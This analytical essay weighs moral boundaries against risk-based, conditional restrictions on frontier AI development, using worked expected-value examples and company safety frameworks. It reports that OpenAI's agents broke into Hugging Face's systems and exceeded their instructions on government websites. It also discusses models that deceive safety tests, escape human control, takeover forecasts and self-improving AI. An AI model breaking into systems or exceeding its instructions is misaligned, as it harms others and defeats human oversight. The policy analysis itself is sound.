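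A rise in the benefits lost to a restriction can undermine the risk-based case for it even if nothing has become safer. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and a restriction that prevents it deprives society of 5 units of benefits. The restriction is worth keeping as long as the probability of catastrophe is above 5%, so a 10% risk justifies it. If better models raise the lost benefits to 12 units, the break-even point rises to 12%, and a 10% risk no longer justifies the restriction. If the better models have also raised the risk to 15%, the restriction is justified again, but a legislator who hears only about the new benefits will wrongly conclude that it isn't.

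Showing that the risk itself has fallen requires a different kind of evidence. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes safety progress (the ability to develop new capabilities safely) from risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it). A reliable way to detect deception in a model would count as safety progress, but a record score on a coding test would not.

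Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from building AI depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models, so it isn't a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of the dice. If he is right, two companies with equally capable models can pose very different risks. The risk could also fall because developers became more careful, then rise again when a less careful company caught up.

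The table shows how three kinds of restriction would respond to four possible changes. The moral boundary in the table doesn't depend on a risk estimate.

| What happens | Rule that follows the evidence | Moral boundary | Prohibition with a lifting condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger visibly rises | Tightens, if officials act in time | Stays, and may gain supporters | Stays, with more reason to keep it |
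| The danger falls | Loosens | Stays | Ends, if whoever decides recognizes the change |
| AI improves and no disaster happens | Comes under pressure to loosen | Stays, unless people get used to what it forbids | Stays, unless people mistake usefulness for safety |
| Experts keep disagreeing | May never start | Stays | Stays, perhaps permanently |

### When the danger becomes visible

The clearest recent test of the first case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Senators from both parties demanded information from the company (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). One of them, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, combined a moral accusation with a risk claim when he called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging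 Face breach*, 2026).

Hawley also chaired a hearing on "rogue AI" on September 30, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Hawley proposed making developers liable for the damage their systems cause, or "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI, seeking a court order to keep its agents out of other people's computer systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

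Liability and court orders are sensible responses to a break-in, but neither stops a company from training a more capable model.

The incident didn't lead to a firmer restriction partly because it changed estimates of the danger without settling what the US would lose by slowing down. Liu reports that senators split over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. President Trump said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes". Two senators could agree that the risk had doubled and still vote differently if one thought a slowdown would slightly reduce economic growth and the other thought it would lose the US its lead over China.

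In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) answer that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. That seems right, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies would slow down as much as American ones.

Some individuals did change their positions substantially. In 2023, Paul Christiano thought a pause in the West alone would have ambiguous effects. By November 2026, he saw a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and was calling for a pause until alignment and security were much better, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei's position changed less. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that recent months had convinced him to slow the growth of AI capabilities as well as invest in preventing harm. But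 two months later he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

People who had already drawn a moral line didn't need to revise their position. Holly Elmore wanted a pause both before and after the break-in. That is an advantage when danger rises quickly, since she didn't need an incident to support one. People who follow the evidence may agree with her only once there is little time left to act.

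Support based on alarming events may also fade when the news improves. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), Leicht describes a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco that grows and shrinks by the week. It favors "pacing", which means speeding AI up when security is good and slowing it down when institutions can't cope, but he complains that no one knows how this would work in practice. A movement that wants to use the next incident therefore needs a bill ready before it happens.

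### If the danger falls

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, thinks people worry far too much that restrictions would stay in place after AI had become safe. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), she compares this worry to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it.

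By contrast, the blogger wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on heavy investment. In the blogger's view, a pause would scare investors away and probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little funding, and the money might not return even if the law changed. The blogger also considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

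A permanent stop to AI seems unlikely, because investors have abandoned it before and come back. Grace is confident that a useful technology will return, but people could wait decades for it. From the 1970s until the 2000s, US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that was killing about half a million people a year worldwide. They did so for safety reasons, and the rule lasted without anyone having to believe that the vaccines were immoral.

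A risk-based justification therefore doesn't guarantee that officials will lift a restriction when the risk falls. Someone has to be responsible for checking. With a lifting condition, researchers at least have a target and can demand a decision when they think they have met it. They can't do this with a moral boundary, and a company that found a reliable method of control would have to persuade the public that the restriction had never been about control.

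### A year without a disaster

The third case, in which AI keeps improving and nothing terrible happens, is probably the hardest for anyone who relies on risk claims, because each safe release feels like evidence that the warnings were wrong. Like Challenger's nine safe flights, these releases are only weak evidence, especially if each model is more capable than the last.

A quiet year may also mean that companies have stopped looking for problems. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project warns that if rules block a model when its developer can't show that it is safe, companies have a reason not to deploy models publicly or set them tasks on which they might misbehave, such as cybersecurity tests. Without the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the public would have known less about what OpenAI's agents could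 do, but the agents would have been no safer.

The absence of a disaster does not weaken the argument for a moral boundary, but it may weaken public support for that boundary if people come to see the forbidden thing as ordinary.

### When experts keep disagreeing

Westover mainly criticizes a popular proposal for slowing AI. A company would have to make a safety case, an argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to stop development until it had answered their objections.

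Westover thinks this would probably fail, because nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgments, under heavy pressure to let companies continue. Companies would likely carry on dangerously with official approval. Auditors could also be too strict, delaying the benefits of AI or letting an adversary get ahead.

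Even a perfect test might come too late. Westover imagines a magic box that shows whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A company that followed its results could still develop a dangerous training method, which someone might then steal from a badly secured network. Companies should also start slowing down before the danger is imminent, because stopping may take longer than expected.

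In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI development, one participant argued that testing models and pausing differ mainly in timing, since a bad enough test result would require a pause anyway. Another replied that each round of tests improves the next and might produce results that convince sceptics. Both could be right, in which case the choice depends on how quickly the tests improve and how close the danger is.

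Westover would start with rules that don't require anyone to judge a particular model. For example, a rule could bar companies from using models less than six months old, or any model made after January 2026, to do AI research. These rules would stay fixed for a while, like a moral boundary, but the argument for them is entirely about risk.

### What an unreliable test costs

A simple calculation shows when a fixed rule is better than a conditional one. All the figures are illustrative. As before, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 and lifting the restriction brings a gain of 5, so the restriction is worth keeping while the probability of catastrophe exceeds 5%.

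The true risk has fallen to 1% with probability q, and otherwise is still 10%, as it was when the law passed. If it has fallen, lifting the restriction gains 5 and adds an expected loss of 1, for a net gain of 4. If it hasn't, the added expected loss is 10, for a net loss of 5.

Officials can test whether the risk has fallen. In this hypothetical, the tests are always correct in the 1% case but give a false safe result 30% of the time in the 10% case.

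- A fixed boundary never lifts. Its cost is the net gain of 4 that society misses if the risk has fallen, or 4q on average.
- A conditional rule lifts whenever the tests say the system is safe. Its cost is a net loss of 5, incurred 30% of the time when the risk hasn't fallen, or 1.5(1 − q) on average.

The boundary is better when 4q is less than 1.5(1 − q), that is, when q is below about 27%. If the tests wrongly clear a dangerous system only 5% of the time, this threshold drops to about 6%. So someone who cares only about consequences can prefer a fixed boundary if the tests are poor and the danger probably hasn't fallen. The case for a conditional rule gets stronger as the tests improve.

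The testing procedure also matters. If a company could retake the test until it passed, and each attempt had an independent 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system, three attempts would raise the error rate to about 66%. The boundary would then be better whenever q was below about 45%. Requiring two independent passes would cut the error rate to 9% and the threshold for q to about 10%. A model that deceives one test may deceive the second in the same way, so a second pass would probably help less than this.

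A restriction is useful only if a legislature passes it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk has fallen, and the tests have the original 30% error rate. Compared with having no restriction, the fixed boundary is worth 4.1 if it passes and the conditional rule is worth 3.15. The boundary is therefore the better proposal if it is at least 77% as likely to pass as the conditional rule. If the conditional rule had a 20% chance in Congress, the boundary would need a little over 15%.

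The model leaves out false alarms in testing, which would keep a conditional ban in place too long. It includes only one decision, although officials could restore a ban after lifting it, and it holds the lost benefits constant, although they would probably grow as AI improved. It also leaves out other countries, cheating, and the possibility that a ban would give researchers time to make AI safer. Finally, it assumes that a catastrophe is only 20 times as bad as losing the benefits. If it were 200 times as bad, even a 1% risk would justify the ban, and a condition that allowed the ban to be lifted at that risk would be a mistake.

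### Conditions that companies set for themselves

Companies have already tried conditional restrictions on themselves. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). It paused training again on September 25, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites. This time it said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

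Four weeks later, OpenAI said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence that a company will sometimes give something up because of what it finds. But the condition OpenAI set was its own confidence, so nobody outside the company could show that it hadn't been met.

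No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models. He said it had put off pretraining the next one, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails.

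One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post that quotes the announcement, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and was moving on to the next stage. Another thought someone would blow the whistle if the delay were fake. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, which should make faking a delay harder.

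Even if the delay is genuine, it may not postpone dangerous AI by much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the project thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a delay can matter a lot to one company and still make little difference to the world.

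Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI, and Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are similar, but both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

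These results suggest another weakness of conditional restrictions. A company can honestly meet the condition of a restriction that is too small to matter. Advocates should ask both what would end a pause and how much the pause would reduce the risk.

### When companies rewrite the conditions

Developers' safety frameworks, which work much like if-then protocols, were meant to turn such decisions into rules, but the companies that wrote the rules can also change them.

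In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. The revision also removed persuasion from the capabilities the framework tracks. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, a closely related danger, to its own framework, so the two companies moved in nearly opposite directions.

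Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards in May 2025, about a week before first applying it to a new model. The standard no longer required protection against theft by certain insiders with access to the systems that process a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy the model. Anthropic later dropped its pledge to stop developing models if it couldn't control their risks.

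Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since a framework that never changed could not respond to new evidence. Google DeepMind's revision shows that a company can add dangers to its framework as well as remove them. But OpenAI's new clause depends on what a competitor does. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, OpenAI's version adds less risk than it would alone. Two companies reasoning this way could each use the other's release to justify lowering its standards, until both had released models that neither would have released first.

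A reader defending Anthropic in the discussion of its delay argued similarly that someone who expects an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic leads, and 60% if others do, will think that stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The reader's figures imply that the company should continue despite a 20% chance of disaster, which few members of the public would accept. The level of risk at which a company would stop can therefore be far higher than the level at which society would want it to, even if the company cares only about safety.

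Laws can make quiet revisions harder. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. A company can still weaken its own rules under the law, but critics can quote the published changes and the justification.

### Do moral lines wear away too?

The worked example assumed that a fixed boundary would never collapse. A boundary that might collapse while the danger is still high is worth less. Suppose the tests are the same as in the original example, there is a 10% chance that the risk has fallen, and the conditional rule would not collapse. The boundary then loses its advantage over the conditional rule once its chance of collapsing before it does any good exceeds about 23%.

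Companies do abandon moral lines. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military AI project, Google published principles that included a promise not to design AI for weapons. The promise did not depend on a risk estimate, but Google removed it in February 2025, and its leaders' explanation mentioned global competition for leadership in AI. Much the same pressure has loosened conditional commitments. Moral language does little to protect rules that a company can change itself.

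Public attitudes can also change once people start using a technology they had condemned. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans said that producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will. In 1978, when the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born, more than half said they would use the procedure if they were married and couldn't otherwise have a child. Couples who wanted children could see a healthy baby, which was evidence about the procedure's safety but had no obvious bearing on whether it was against God's will.

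By contrast, the prohibition on human cloning has held. A court sent a Chinese scientist to prison for editing the genes of embryos that became twin girls. Hardly anyone relies on cloned or gene-edited babies, so those prohibitions have never been tested by widespread use.

Like cloning, superintelligence is something no one uses yet. But companies would develop it through products that people use every day and research that AI companies already partly automate. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies use AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other, AI systems build their own successors without any human understanding or intervention. A moral line against "AI that improves itself" lies somewhere between the two, and a company can approach it in many small steps, each of which looks normal by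 the time the company takes the next.

Westover's rule against using models made after January 2026 for AI research avoids some of this. The date has no moral significance, and a slightly earlier or later one would do nearly as well. But an inspector could check a model's date much more easily than decide whether an AI system had begun to improve itself.
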